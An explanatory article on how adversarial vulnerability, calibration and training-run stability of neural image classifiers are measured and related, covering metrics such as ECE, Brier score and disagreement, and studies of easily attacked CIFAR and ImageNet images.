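# Adversarial vulnerability, calibration and stability of neural network predictions

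## The three properties and how they are measured

A neural network classifier is a program that learns from labeled examples to sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. Given a photograph, it returns a class, such as "cat" or "truck", and a probability that the class is right. Engineers usually judge such a model by its accuracy, the share of test inputs on which it picks the correct class. Accuracy does not measure three kinds of failure. A change to the photograph too slight for a person to notice can flip the answer (adversarial vulnerability). The probabilities can be wrong, as when only 85% of the answers given at 95% probability are correct (miscalibration). And if engineers retrain the network and change only the random numbers that start the training, the new copy can give a different answer to the same photograph (instability).

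Researchers studied adversarial vulnerability, calibration and stability in largely separate literatures for years, until Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured all three on the same test images in *Improving Uncertainty Estimates through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*. There are two separate questions about how these properties are related. The first is whether the images on which a given model is easiest to attack are also the ones on which its confidence is wrong and its prediction unstable. The second is whether a training method that reduces one of these failures also reduces the others. Answering yes to one question does not settle the other. Both answers also depend heavily on the measures used, because each measure has limitations that can hide a real link or create a false one.

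### From an image to a prediction

An image reaches the network as a list of numbers. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, an image has 32 by 32 pixels and three color values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. The network passes these through its layers and ends with one score per class, which researchers call a logit. Scores can be of any size, positive or negative, so a last step turns them into probabilities. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual formula, the softmax function. With $z_k$ for the score of class $k$ and $K$ for the number of classes,

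$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted class is the one with the highest score, and the confidence is the probability that the formula assigns to it. Suppose a network with three classes gives an image the scores 4, 2 and 1. The probabilities are then 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the network predicts the first class with confidence 0.844.

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others. If the first class is the correct one, the margin here is 2. A negative margin means that the prediction is wrong. Some authors use the margin of the predicted class instead, which can never be negative. As the image changes gradually, the scores change with it, and two classes may eventually tie for the highest score. The set of all inputs where this happens is the decision boundary, and crossing it changes the prediction. The margin is in units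 of score, so it does not directly measure the distance to the boundary in units of pixels. An image with a large margin can still lie close to the boundary if the scores change steeply around the image.

Temperature scaling is the simplest way to correct a model's confidence after training. It divides all scores by one number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the correct classes in held-out data the highest likelihood. Dividing the scores 4, 2 and 1 by $T = 2$ lowers the confidence from 0.844 to 0.63. The order of the scores stays the same, so the predicted class does too. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling achieved most of the improvement in calibration that more elaborate corrections do. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 16.53% to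 1.26%.

Temperature scaling never changes which class has the top score, so the decision boundary and every input's distance from it stay the same. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training networks to be both robust and calibrated, therefore concludes that temperature scaling can calibrate a model but cannot make it more robust.

A deep ensemble is a remedy that takes more computation. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several copies of a network, five by default, and average their predicted probabilities. They train each copy on the full training set, varying only the starting weights and the order of the examples, and they found this to be enough variety. Training each copy on a different random sample of the data made the results worse.

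Models usually perform best on test images that resemble their training images, so researchers also test them on corrupted images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C for this purpose in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and compression artifacts, to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each corruption has five levels of severity. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent for the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure performance on corruptions that were absent from training. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) summarizes an earlier study, which found that accuracy and calibration both deteriorate when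 the test data shift in this way.

Corruptions such as fog do not depend on the network being tested, and an ImageNet-C score is an average over many kinds of corruption. An attacker instead looks for the one small change that does the most harm to a particular network's predictions.

### Vulnerability

The adversarial distance of an input $x$ is the size of the smallest change $\delta$ that makes the model $f$ predict another class:

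$$d(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$$

The symbol $\|\delta\|_2$ stands for the Euclidean length of $\delta$, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each of the 3,072 numbers. Other measures of size include the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single number, and the $\ell_0$ norm, which counts how many numbers change. The choice of norm matters because a model that withstands faint changes spread over the whole image may still fail when an attacker alters a few pixels a lot.

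Papers also differ on what counts as a successful attack. Qin and colleagues count any change of prediction, as in the formula. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, count any wrong prediction, so an image that the model already misclassifies has distance zero. This is harmless when comparing whole models, but not when comparing inputs. If a researcher sorts test images by distance, the misclassified ones come first by definition, so the "easily attacked" group will have low accuracy whatever the network is like. If the network's confidence on that group is high, the group will also look miscalibrated. Defining success as a change of prediction avoids this circularity.

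A model's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and keeps classifying correctly under every change up to a size limit $\varepsilon$. Suppose a model misclassifies one of ten images, and the smallest changes that make it misclassify the other nine have sizes 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5. Its ordinary accuracy is 90%. Its robust accuracy is 60% at a limit of 0.25, because six images are still classified correctly under every allowed change, and 40% at a limit of 0.6. Plotting robust accuracy against the limit gives a curve. The curves of two models can cross, and often do in practice, so the model that is more robust at one limit may be less robust at another. Scionis and colleagues re-ranked published defenses at limits other than the customary one, and on CIFAR-10, with Euclidean distance, 17 of them moved by at least five places.

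Neither quantity is easy to compute. Finding the exact distance is NP-hard, as Chiron and colleagues note, and the known exact methods become impractically slow as networks grow. Researchers therefore run an attack, which searches for a small change to the input that alters the prediction. Qin and colleagues used the attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). It picks a target class and minimizes the sum of two terms, with a constant setting their relative weight. The first term is the squared size of the change. The second is the amount by which the highest-scoring other class outscores the target, and it falls to zero once the target wins. The search follows the slope of this sum downhill, adjusting all pixels slightly at each step.

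The attack gives an upper bound on the distance. If it finds a change of size 0.5 that flips the prediction, the true distance is 0.5 or less. A smaller change may exist in a direction the search never tried, because the search descends to a local minimum, which may not be the global one. If the attack finds no change within a size limit that flips the prediction, one may still exist. Measured robust accuracy is therefore also an upper bound, because it counts an input as robust when the attack misses a change that would have flipped a correct prediction.

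On small networks, researchers can check how loose these bounds are. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) posed the question as an optimization problem that a solver can settle exactly. For every test image on two networks, the solver either found a working attack or proved that none exists. Such methods quickly become slow as networks grow. In *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022), an improved solver had one hour per test to determine whether any change of a given size could succeed, and it settled 51 of 90 tests on a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with about 5,000 units. Faster methods prove only a lower bound, a size below which no attack can succeed. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compared such lower bounds with the upper bounds from a standard attack for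 ten handwritten digits. On networks with ordinary training or training against attacks, the lower bounds were 1.5 to 5 times smaller. The true distance lies between the two bounds, and the gap alone doesn't show which bound is loose.

Attacks are the main way to measure the adversarial vulnerability of large networks, and researchers keep finding better ones. The usual benchmark uses AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks. Scionis and colleagues assembled combinations from a larger pool. When changes to the input were measured by Euclidean distance, these combinations did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defenses at the smallest computing budget tested.

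A loose bound is a problem for uses that need the actual distances, but it can still rank images from least to most robust if the attack overstates all distances by about the same proportion. If the attack works well on some images and badly on others, the ranking is also unreliable, because the images on which the attack fails look more robust than they are.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of predictions with confidence 0.8 should be correct. Guo and colleagues require that $\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$ for all $p$, where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ is the true class and $\hat{P}$ is the confidence.

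Nobody can check this condition directly on a finite test set, because hardly any two images receive exactly the same confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) gets around this by grouping. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into $M$ intervals, or bins, usually of equal width, and sorts the $n$ predictions into them by confidence. For each bin $B_m$ it compares the average confidence with the accuracy, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

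$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a test set of 100 images falls into two bins.

| Images | Confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 0.70 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.09. On average the model's confidence is nine percentage points away from its accuracy.

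The absolute value in the formula discards the direction of the error, which the signed version keeps. Subtracting accuracy from confidence makes overconfidence positive, and the example gives +0.09 because the model is overconfident in both bins. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, instead subtracts confidence from accuracy, which makes overconfidence negative. In the signed version, errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose 31 of the 40 less confident predictions are correct instead of 22. The accuracy in that bin is now 0.775, above the confidence of 0.70, and the signed error is 0.6 × 0.05 − 0.4 × 0.075 = 0, while the ECE is still 0.06. Chiron and colleagues argue that such cancellation is rare in practice because networks tend to err in the same direction throughout. Reporting both numbers shows whether it has occurred, since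 they are equal in size only when nothing cancels.

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, needs no bins. It is the squared difference between each class probability and the truth (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others), averaged over classes and images, so lower is better. For the network with probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, the score is 0.013 if the first class is correct and about 0.50 if the second is. Some papers sum over the classes without dividing by their number, which makes scores from different papers hard to compare. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. Overconfidence and underconfidence both make the expected score worse.

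The Brier score does not measure calibration alone. Lane describes how such scores split into miscalibration, minus the model's ability to separate easy cases from hard ones, plus the uncertainty in the data. In the two-bin example, scoring whether each prediction is correct gives the 100 images a Brier score of 0.1635. Miscalibration contributes 0.0105, the uncertainty from the overall accuracy of 76% contributes 0.1824, and the difference in accuracy between the two bins subtracts 0.0294. Perfectly correcting the confidence would therefore lower the score only slightly. Two models can have the same calibration but very different Brier scores, so papers tend to report the score alongside the ECE rather than in its place.

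### What the expected calibration error misses

The ECE has still become the standard measure of calibration. Most of the evidence on how calibration relates to the other two properties relies on it, so its weaknesses deserve some attention.

The ECE depends on the number of bins. In the variant where the model is overconfident on 60 images and underconfident on 40, the ECE is 0.06 with two bins but zero with one, because the average confidence over all 100 images, 0.85, equals the overall accuracy. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the apparent error, since opposite deviations inside a bin cancel. Narrower bins reduce this cancellation but hold fewer images, so their accuracies are noisier. No number of bins is right for every case. Guo and colleagues used 15, and values between 10 and 20 are common. The choice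 can matter even within that range. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that for GPT-5.2, a language model, on the question set MMLU, the ECE differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins. The model repeatedly gave confidences such as 90, 95 and 100, so a small shift in the edge of a bin moved many answers at once.

In small samples, the error is in the other direction, and the ECE is too high. If a perfectly calibrated model classifies ten images with confidence 0.8, eight correct answers would give a gap of zero, but chance often produces seven or nine, and the measured accuracy misses 0.8 by 0.097 on average. Because the ECE uses the absolute value of the gap, misses above and below 0.8 don't cancel out. With 1,000 images in the bin, the average miss is 0.010. Spreading those images over 15 bins makes the noise roughly four times as large. Lane, citing simulations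 with two bias-reduced versions of the measure, says that reliably detecting a calibration error of 10% requires at least 500 samples, and an error of 2% requires 10,000. The whole CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so a researcher who divides it into ten groups by how easily the images are attacked has 1,000 in each, and small differences between the groups may be only noise.

A better estimator can only partly solve this problem, according to Chatterjee and Barber (2026) in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*. They consider yes-or-no labels and a squared version of the ECE, and restate a proof that no estimator is reliable for all possible data. However large the sample, there is some distribution on which the estimate is off, on average, by a fixed amount, as much as 0.125 for a model whose probabilities vary around one half. This happens when miscalibration changes erratically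 between neighboring confidence values, and estimation is more promising when it changes smoothly. Their own measure sorts the test inputs by predicted probability, multiplies each input's error by its neighbor's, and averages the products. Under perfect calibration, neighbors' errors are unrelated and the products average to zero. The measure needs no bins, and its expected value never exceeds the true error. Binned ECE lacks this kind of guarantee and can be zero for a miscalibrated model.

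The ECE also assesses only the top class. Suppose a model gives three classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on a large set of images, and the true frequencies are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Its ECE is zero, although it swaps the frequencies of the second and third classes. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that for this reason an ECE of zero is too weak a condition for some results that link calibration to disagreement between models. Checking each class separately is a stricter test. Binning the whole list of probabilities at once would be stricter still, but as *V-ECE* (2026) notes, this scales poorly with the number of classes, and most bins would be empty.

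Differences in accuracy also complicate comparisons of ECE between groups of inputs. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so an overconfident model's gap between confidence and accuracy cannot exceed its error rate. On a group of images that the model gets right 99% of the time, overconfidence can add at most 0.01 to the ECE, while on a group with 70% accuracy it can add up to 0.30. Guo and colleagues saw something similar between datasets. On house numbers from street photographs, a network had an ECE of only 0.44%, but its error rate was just 1.98%, so in proportion to its errors it was about as miscalibrated as the networks on harder data. A group with many errors will therefore tend to have a higher ECE for reasons that may have little to do with attacks, and a fair comparison has to account for accuracy.

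*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* points out that models differ in the overall scale of their confidence, which can mask other trends when models are compared. A single temperature can correct this difference. A training method that lowers the raw ECE may only have shifted that scale, and comparing both models after temperature scaling shows whether any advantage remains.

### Stability

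Stability means here that a prediction survives retraining. (Hendrycks and Dietterich use the same word for something else, namely whether one model's prediction stays put while the image changes slightly.) To measure it, researchers train the same network $M$ times with different random seeds and compare the outputs. Qin and colleagues use the variance of the predicted probability, averaged over the $N$ test inputs:

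$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{M-1} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left(p_{m,i} - \bar{p}_i\right)^2$$

Here $p_{m,i}$ is the probability that run $m$ gives for input $i$, and $\bar{p}_i$ is the mean over the runs. Suppose five runs give probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3 for the correct class of one image. The mean is 0.7. The deviations are 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.4, their squares add up to 0.26, and dividing by 4 gives a variance of 0.065.

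The variance measures stability when it is computed on the probability of a fixed class, such as the correct one. If it is computed on each run's confidence in whichever class that run predicts, two runs that predict "cat" at 0.9 and "dog" at 0.9 have a variance of zero even though they disagree.

The disagreement rate, or churn, compares only the predicted classes, not their probabilities. Kirsch and Gal define it as the probability that two separately trained models predict different classes for a randomly drawn input. If the five-run example has only two classes, four runs predict the correct class and one does not. Four of the ten possible pairs of runs therefore disagree, so the disagreement rate on this image is 0.4.

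Disagreement and variance can rank stability in opposite orders. If two runs of a two-class model give one class probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the variance is only 0.0002, but the runs predict different classes. If they give it probabilities of 0.99 and 0.60, the variance is 0.076, hundreds of times as large, but the runs predict the same class. Disagreement is the better measure when only the predicted class is used, and variance is better when the probabilities feed into a further calculation.

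Variance has a serious weakness as a way to judge training methods. It falls whenever all probabilities move toward the uniform distribution, in which every class has the same probability, even if no predicted class changes. Moving each probability in the five-run example halfway to 0.5, the uniform value for two classes, gives 0.7, 0.65, 0.55, 0.7 and 0.4. This halves every deviation from the mean, so the variance falls to a quarter of its value, from 0.065 to 0.016. Each run still predicts the same class as before, so the disagreement is still 0.4. More generally, moving every probability a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to uniform multiplies the variance by $(1-\lambda)^2$. A method such as label smoothing, which trains the network on slightly less than certain labels, can therefore appear to improve stability simply by making the network less confident.

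Temperature scaling behaves less regularly because it works on the scores, not the probabilities. A very high temperature drives all variance to zero, but a moderate one can increase the variance on inputs where the runs are nearly certain. With two classes, two runs that give probabilities of 0.999 and 0.99 differ by 0.009. At a temperature of 2, they give about 0.969 and 0.909 and differ by 0.06. The disagreement rate is the same at every temperature, so it is the safer measure for comparing methods that change the confidence.

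Deep ensembles instead lower the variance by averaging the predictions of several networks, which works even if no single network is more stable. If the deviations of the individual runs are independent, the average of five networks varies across ensembles with one fifth of the variance of a single network, or 0.013 in the example. An ensemble of five requires five times the training and five times the computation for each prediction.

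### The case for reporting accuracy as well

A useless model can score perfectly on all three properties. One example is a model that ignores the image, gives each of ten classes a probability of 10%, and breaks the tie by a fixed rule, so that it always predicts "airplane". On a test set with equally many images from each class, its confidence and accuracy are both 0.10, so its ECE is zero. Retraining changes nothing, so the variance and the disagreement rate are also zero. No change to an image can alter the prediction, so the adversarial distance is infinite for every input.

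Robust accuracy does show that this model is poor, because it counts only correct answers and is 10% for any size limit. The Brier score shows this less clearly. A perfect model scores 0 and this model scores 0.09, the same as a fully confident model that is wrong on 45% of the images.

Real methods can move a network part of the way toward the constant model. Anything that makes a network more cautious or less responsive to its input may improve its calibration, variance and adversarial distances together, but it may do this by discarding information the network needs to tell the classes apart. A gain on the three measures therefore means little without the network's accuracy.

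## Whether easily attacked inputs are also miscalibrated and unstable

Qin and colleagues attacked several ordinary image classifiers on every test image and compared the easily attacked images with the rest. Predictions on the easily attacked images were less stable on every dataset they tried, and calibration was generally worse, with one exception. Networks also make more mistakes on easily attacked images, which would produce part of this pattern in almost any classifier, so how much the experiment reveals depends on how large that part is.

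### The ten-group experiment

Qin and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack against a trained network on each of its uncorrupted test images. They tried three values for the attack's weighting constant, with up to 500 steps for each value. The attack changed the network's prediction on every image.

They then sorted the images by adversarial distance and divided them into ten equal groups, from the most easily attacked to the least. For each group they computed the accuracy, the average confidence, the ECE and the variance over about five training runs.

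| Dataset | Classes | Network | Accuracy | Images per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ResNet-29 | 91.4% | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 79.4% | 1,000 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | ResNet-101 | 77.7% | 2,500 |

All three are convolutional networks, which scan the image with small filters. The first number in each name is roughly the number of layers, and the wide network has ten times the usual number of filters per layer. The first version of the paper also used a simpler network, with seven convolutional layers, on SVHN, a collection of house numbers from street photographs.

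Accuracy and confidence both rose with adversarial distance. Confidence was higher than accuracy in every group on all four datasets, and the gap was generally largest on the easily attacked images. The ECE was close to zero on the images that were hardest to attack.

The general trend also held on ImageNet, but there, unlike on the other datasets, the most easily attacked tenth of inputs was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that the larger training set and less overfitting may be the reason. (A network overfits when it memorizes its training images instead of learning features that carry over to new ones.) The ten-group experiment does not test this hypothesis.

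The stability result held on all four datasets, with much higher variance between runs for easily attacked images than for the others. Qin and colleagues call this and the calibration result surprising, because adversarial distance is measured in the space of images while calibration and variance depend on the network's outputs. They took the results as a reason to soften the training labels of easily attacked images.

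### A boundary that moves between training runs

The link to stability is less surprising if one considers what retraining does to the decision boundary. Suppose that an image lies at distance $d$ from the boundary of one network. A second network, trained with another random seed, puts its boundary in a slightly different place. Suppose also that the shift, measured along the shortest path from the image to the boundary, follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The prediction flips if the boundary moves toward the image by more than $d$, which happens with probability

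$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

| Distance from the boundary | Chance that retraining flips the prediction |
|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 31% |
| 1 s | 16% |
| 2 s | 2.3% |
| 3 s | 0.13% |

The formula is an illustration with crude assumptions, but it explains why instability should be concentrated in the first few groups and almost absent from the last ones. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) uses a similar picture, with two curves for the boundaries of two equally accurate models. The models disagree on the inputs between the curves. Accuracy depends only on how many answers are wrong, so it can be the same for both models even when that region is large.

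A similar argument applies to calibration. Suppose that the network's boundary misses the true border between two classes by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation $s$. A prediction at distance $d$ from the network's boundary is then right with probability $\Phi(d/s)$, which is 69% at $0.5s$ and 98% at $2s$. The network would be calibrated if its confidence rose with distance at this rate. If its scores are too steep and its confidence reaches 95% at $0.5s$, it is overconfident by 26 percentage points there. At $2s$ it can be overconfident by at most about 2 points. Scores that are too steep everywhere therefore cause most of their overconfidence near the boundary.

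In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022) measured how much decision boundaries differ between training runs, though not in units of distance. They picked three random training images from CIFAR-10 and took the plane through all three in the space of possible images, where most points are blends of the three. They then compared the classes that two separately trained networks predicted at 2,500 points in the plane, and repeated this for 500 planes. Two runs of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, agreed on 83.74% of the points. Two runs of a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, agreed on 75.13%.

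These figures are consistent with a moving boundary. The ResNet-18 had a test accuracy of 95.3%. Two networks with this accuracy can disagree on at most 9.4% of the test images, because at least one of them is wrong wherever they disagree. But they disagreed on about 16% of the points in the planes, so disagreement is more common on blends than on real images, as expected if blends lie closer to the boundaries.

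Agreement between runs also depends on the training procedure. ResNet-18 runs agreed on 79.81% of the points with Adam, a common optimizer, and on 87.22% with sharpness-aware minimization, which favors solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the training error. The typical shift $s$ can therefore vary with training even when the dataset is fixed. Its size in pixels can't be determined from the overlap between regions, so these results don't establish how many CIFAR-10 test images lie within a distance $s$ of the boundary.

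Sometimes the boundary changes shape between runs as well as shifting. Somepalli and colleagues varied the width of ResNet-18 and gave 20% of the training images random wrong labels. Very narrow and very wide networks had smooth boundaries that were much the same in every run. At an intermediate width, where the network was only just able to fit most of its training data, the classes broke up into many small regions that differed from run to run. An image far from any boundary in one run can therefore lie inside a new fragment in the next. The formula does not account for this. A standard ResNet-18 is much wider than the network in which this fragmentation occurred.

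The formula also assumes a single flat boundary, which is wrong even for standard networks. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the nearest boundary point to each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 test images. They then repeated the search for up to 50 directions, each perpendicular to those already found. If the boundary were flat, a step perpendicular to the shortest path would run parallel to the boundary and never reach it. Instead, they found that the boundary was only slightly farther away in many directions.

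Many parts of the boundary therefore lie close to each image, and retraining could move any of them to the image's other side. If ten such parts each lay at a distance of $2s$ and moved independently, the chance of a flip would be about 21% instead of 2.3%. The parts presumably move together to some extent, so the real figure would be lower. In either case, the chance of a flip falls with distance, which is enough to account for the ten-group result.

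### How much of the trend comes from difficulty

The moving boundary is a reason to expect the pattern, but the ten groups differ in accuracy as well as in distance from the boundary. A group's overconfidence cannot exceed its error rate, so the rise in accuracy from group to group forces some of the decline in ECE by itself.

Consider an invented network whose confidence always lies halfway between its accuracy and 100%.

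| Accuracy of the group | Confidence | Gap | Gap divided by error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 20 points | 0.5 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 points | 0.5 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 |
| 99.9% | 99.95% | 0.05 points | 0.5 |

The gap falls by a factor of 400 from the first group to the last, but in proportion to its errors the network is equally overconfident in all four. A chart of its ECE would look much like the one for CIFAR-10, but we could learn nothing about attacks from it, since any way of sorting the images from hard to easy would produce the same curve. The last column removes this effect of difficulty. If the values in that column also fell with distance in a real network, difficulty could not be the whole explanation.

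Chance adds to the decline, because random variation in the number of correct answers inflates the ECE more for hard groups than for easy ones. The ECE curve would therefore fall even for a perfectly calibrated network. In such a network, a hard group of 1,000 images whose confidences spread evenly over ten bins between 0.33 and 1 would have an ECE of about 0.033 from chance alone. An easy group of the same size, with every confidence near 0.995, would have an ECE of only about 0.002.

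Noise does not explain the overconfidence itself. Qin and colleagues plotted average confidence and accuracy separately, and noise does not inflate the difference between these two averages in the same way. A calibrated network's average confidence would be above its accuracy in about half the groups, but their networks' confidence was above accuracy in all forty groups across the four datasets. However, with 1,000 images per group, the measured accuracies of two neighboring groups can differ by 4 points by chance, even if the network is right 70% of the time in both.

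Variance has a related problem, which comes from converting scores into probabilities. With two classes, a small change in the margin changes the probability $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. Suppose retraining typically changes every image's margin by 0.5. An image with a probability of 0.5 then varies by about 0.125 between runs, and an image with a probability of 0.99 by about 0.005, so the variance of the first is roughly 640 times that of the second. Easily attacked images may therefore have higher variance only because their probabilities are less extreme, and not because retraining alters the network more around them. Comparing the disagreement rates of the ten groups would at least show how often the predicted class changes.

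Averages over large groups also make a relationship look tighter than it is for single images. Suppose the correlation between distance and some measure of instability is only 0.2 across individual images. The averages of ten groups of 1,000 images would still have a correlation of about 0.99 with distance, because the differences between images within a group cancel out. A smooth curve over ten groups is good evidence that a trend exists, but it doesn't show that an engineer could predict from one image's distance whether the network's confidence in its answer is misplaced.

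The ImageNet exception is hard to explain by difficulty alone. The most easily attacked tenth of inputs has the lowest accuracy, and so the most room for overconfidence, yet it is relatively well calibrated.

Qin and colleagues suggest overfitting as one possible reason. Another is that two classes tie for the highest probability at the boundary, so confidence there cannot exceed 50%. If a network is right on 40% of the images that lie almost exactly on its boundary, it can be overconfident by at most 10 points. The gap between confidence and accuracy is then small very close to the boundary because confidence is low, and small far away because accuracy is high, and it may be largest somewhere in between. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them similar breeds of dog, so a tenth of its images may lie close to a tie, while far fewer do on CIFAR-10. Dividing the CIFAR-10 list into smaller groups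 could test this explanation. If it is right, the gap should also shrink on CIFAR-10 at the smallest distances.

### What kind of images are easy to attack

Easily attacked images may be difficult because they are unusual. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, scored the images of four datasets in five ways, each meant to capture how well the rest of the data represents an image. The first score was adversarial distance, measured with the Carlini-Wagner attack. The second was the average confidence of a set of networks of different sizes, trained on different parts of the data, and the third was the agreement between those networks. The fourth was how much the output for an image changes when a trained network continues training on other data. The fifth was the strongest privacy protection, applied by adding noise during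 training, under which networks still classify the image reliably.

The five scores were strongly correlated overall. They also gave broadly the same results when Carlini and colleagues changed the architecture or the training settings, which suggests that how easily an image can be attacked depends largely on the image itself and the dataset, and less on the network.

People mostly agreed with the rankings. In a study with 400 participants and more than 100,000 images, each participant saw nine random images of one class at a time and picked the best or the worst example. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the most easily attacked tenth of the images received 25% of the choices for the worst example, compared with the 10% expected from random choice. Many of the outliers in CIFAR-10 were ambiguous or misleading, and several had the wrong label.

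On the three smaller datasets, adversarial distance correlated very strongly with the change under continued training. Carlini and colleagues give an explanation similar to the moving-boundary picture. The attack moves the image until it crosses the boundary, whereas continued training moves the boundary while the image stays fixed. Both measures therefore depend on the distance between the image and the boundary.

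This supports a link between vulnerability and instability, but under a different definition of stability. Continued training starts from the first network's weights, whereas training with a new random seed starts from scratch. Carlini and colleagues avoided training the second network that way because the randomness of training made the rankings unreliable. The difference between two independent runs on a single image is evidently noisy, so a researcher needs more runs, or an average over many images, to see a trend. On ImageNet, adversarial distance correlated most strongly with agreement and confidence. The agreement score uses separately trained networks, but they also differed in size and training data.

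The rankings sometimes disagreed, and these cases help to distinguish inputs that are close to the decision boundary from inputs that are hard to classify. The clearest case is the digit "1" in MNIST, which networks classify with extremely high confidence even though a small change is enough to turn it into another digit. If the networks are also nearly always right about it, as seems likely for such an easy digit, they can hardly be overconfident, so these images are both easily attacked and well calibrated. Being close to the boundary is therefore not enough to make a prediction miscalibrated.

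The opposite case, a confident prediction on an image close to the boundary, may be more harmful. Carlini and colleagues found training images of this kind that networks did not learn when noise was added to training. One, from the clothing dataset Fashion-MNIST, looks like a dress but is labeled "shirt". Networks can reach high confidence on such an image only by memorizing it. About 10% of the 5,000 most easily attacked training images were of this kind. A new image that resembles one of them may get a confident prediction for no good reason, which would produce overconfidence near the boundary. Carlini and colleagues did not measure calibration, so this mechanism is a guess.

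### Comparing images with the same confidence

Distance and confidence are hard to separate because both depend on the margin. If $m$ is the margin of the predicted class and $g$ is the rate at which it falls per unit of change along the steepest path, the distance to the boundary is roughly

$$d \approx \frac{m}{g}$$

With two classes, a margin of 2 means a confidence of 0.88. If the margin falls by 4 per unit of distance, the boundary is 0.5 away. If it falls by 20, the boundary is 0.1 away, but the confidence is still 0.88. Sorting images by distance to the boundary, as the ten-group experiment does, therefore sorts them partly by confidence and partly by how steeply the margin falls.

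Comparing images with the same confidence would show whether adversarial distance reveals overconfidence or only reflects difficulty. For example, a researcher could take all test images with a confidence between 0.80 and 0.82, split them in half by adversarial distance, and compare the accuracy of the two halves. If the network is right on 70% of the easily attacked half and 90% of the other, then adversarial distance reveals overconfidence that can't be seen from confidence alone. If it is right on about 81% of both, distance adds nothing, and the falling ECE curve reflects difficulty alone. Comparing the disagreement rates of the two halves would test stability in the same way.

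To detect a difference of 3 percentage points at an accuracy of about 80%, such a test needs about 2,800 images in each half, by the usual statistical standards. The CIFAR-10 test set is too small, since a network with 91% accuracy is close to certain about most of its images. ImageNet is more realistic, especially if one pools comparisons across many levels of confidence.

Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, made almost exactly this comparison, but they sorted images by how close each one is to its nearest neighbors instead of by adversarial distance. For each ImageNet validation image, they took the features that the network computes just before its final scores and found the ten other images with the most similar features. An image has high proximity if these neighbors are close, and low proximity if it lies in a sparse region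 of the data, far from them.

They split the images into five groups by proximity and kept the highest and the lowest. They drew 10,000 random images from each of these two groups and matched them with images from the other group on which the network had similar confidence. If confidence were equally reliable in both groups, a network would be equally accurate on the matched images. For more than 80% of the 504 pretrained networks they tested, the accuracies differed by more than chance would explain, and the share was still 72% after a strict correction for the number of tests. Most networks were less accurate on the low-proximity images, which come from sparse regions.

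Both groups of images have the same confidence, so their maximum possible overconfidence is also the same, and the objection about difficulty is no longer convincing. The images from sparse regions may well be harder, but a calibrated network would have given them lower confidence.

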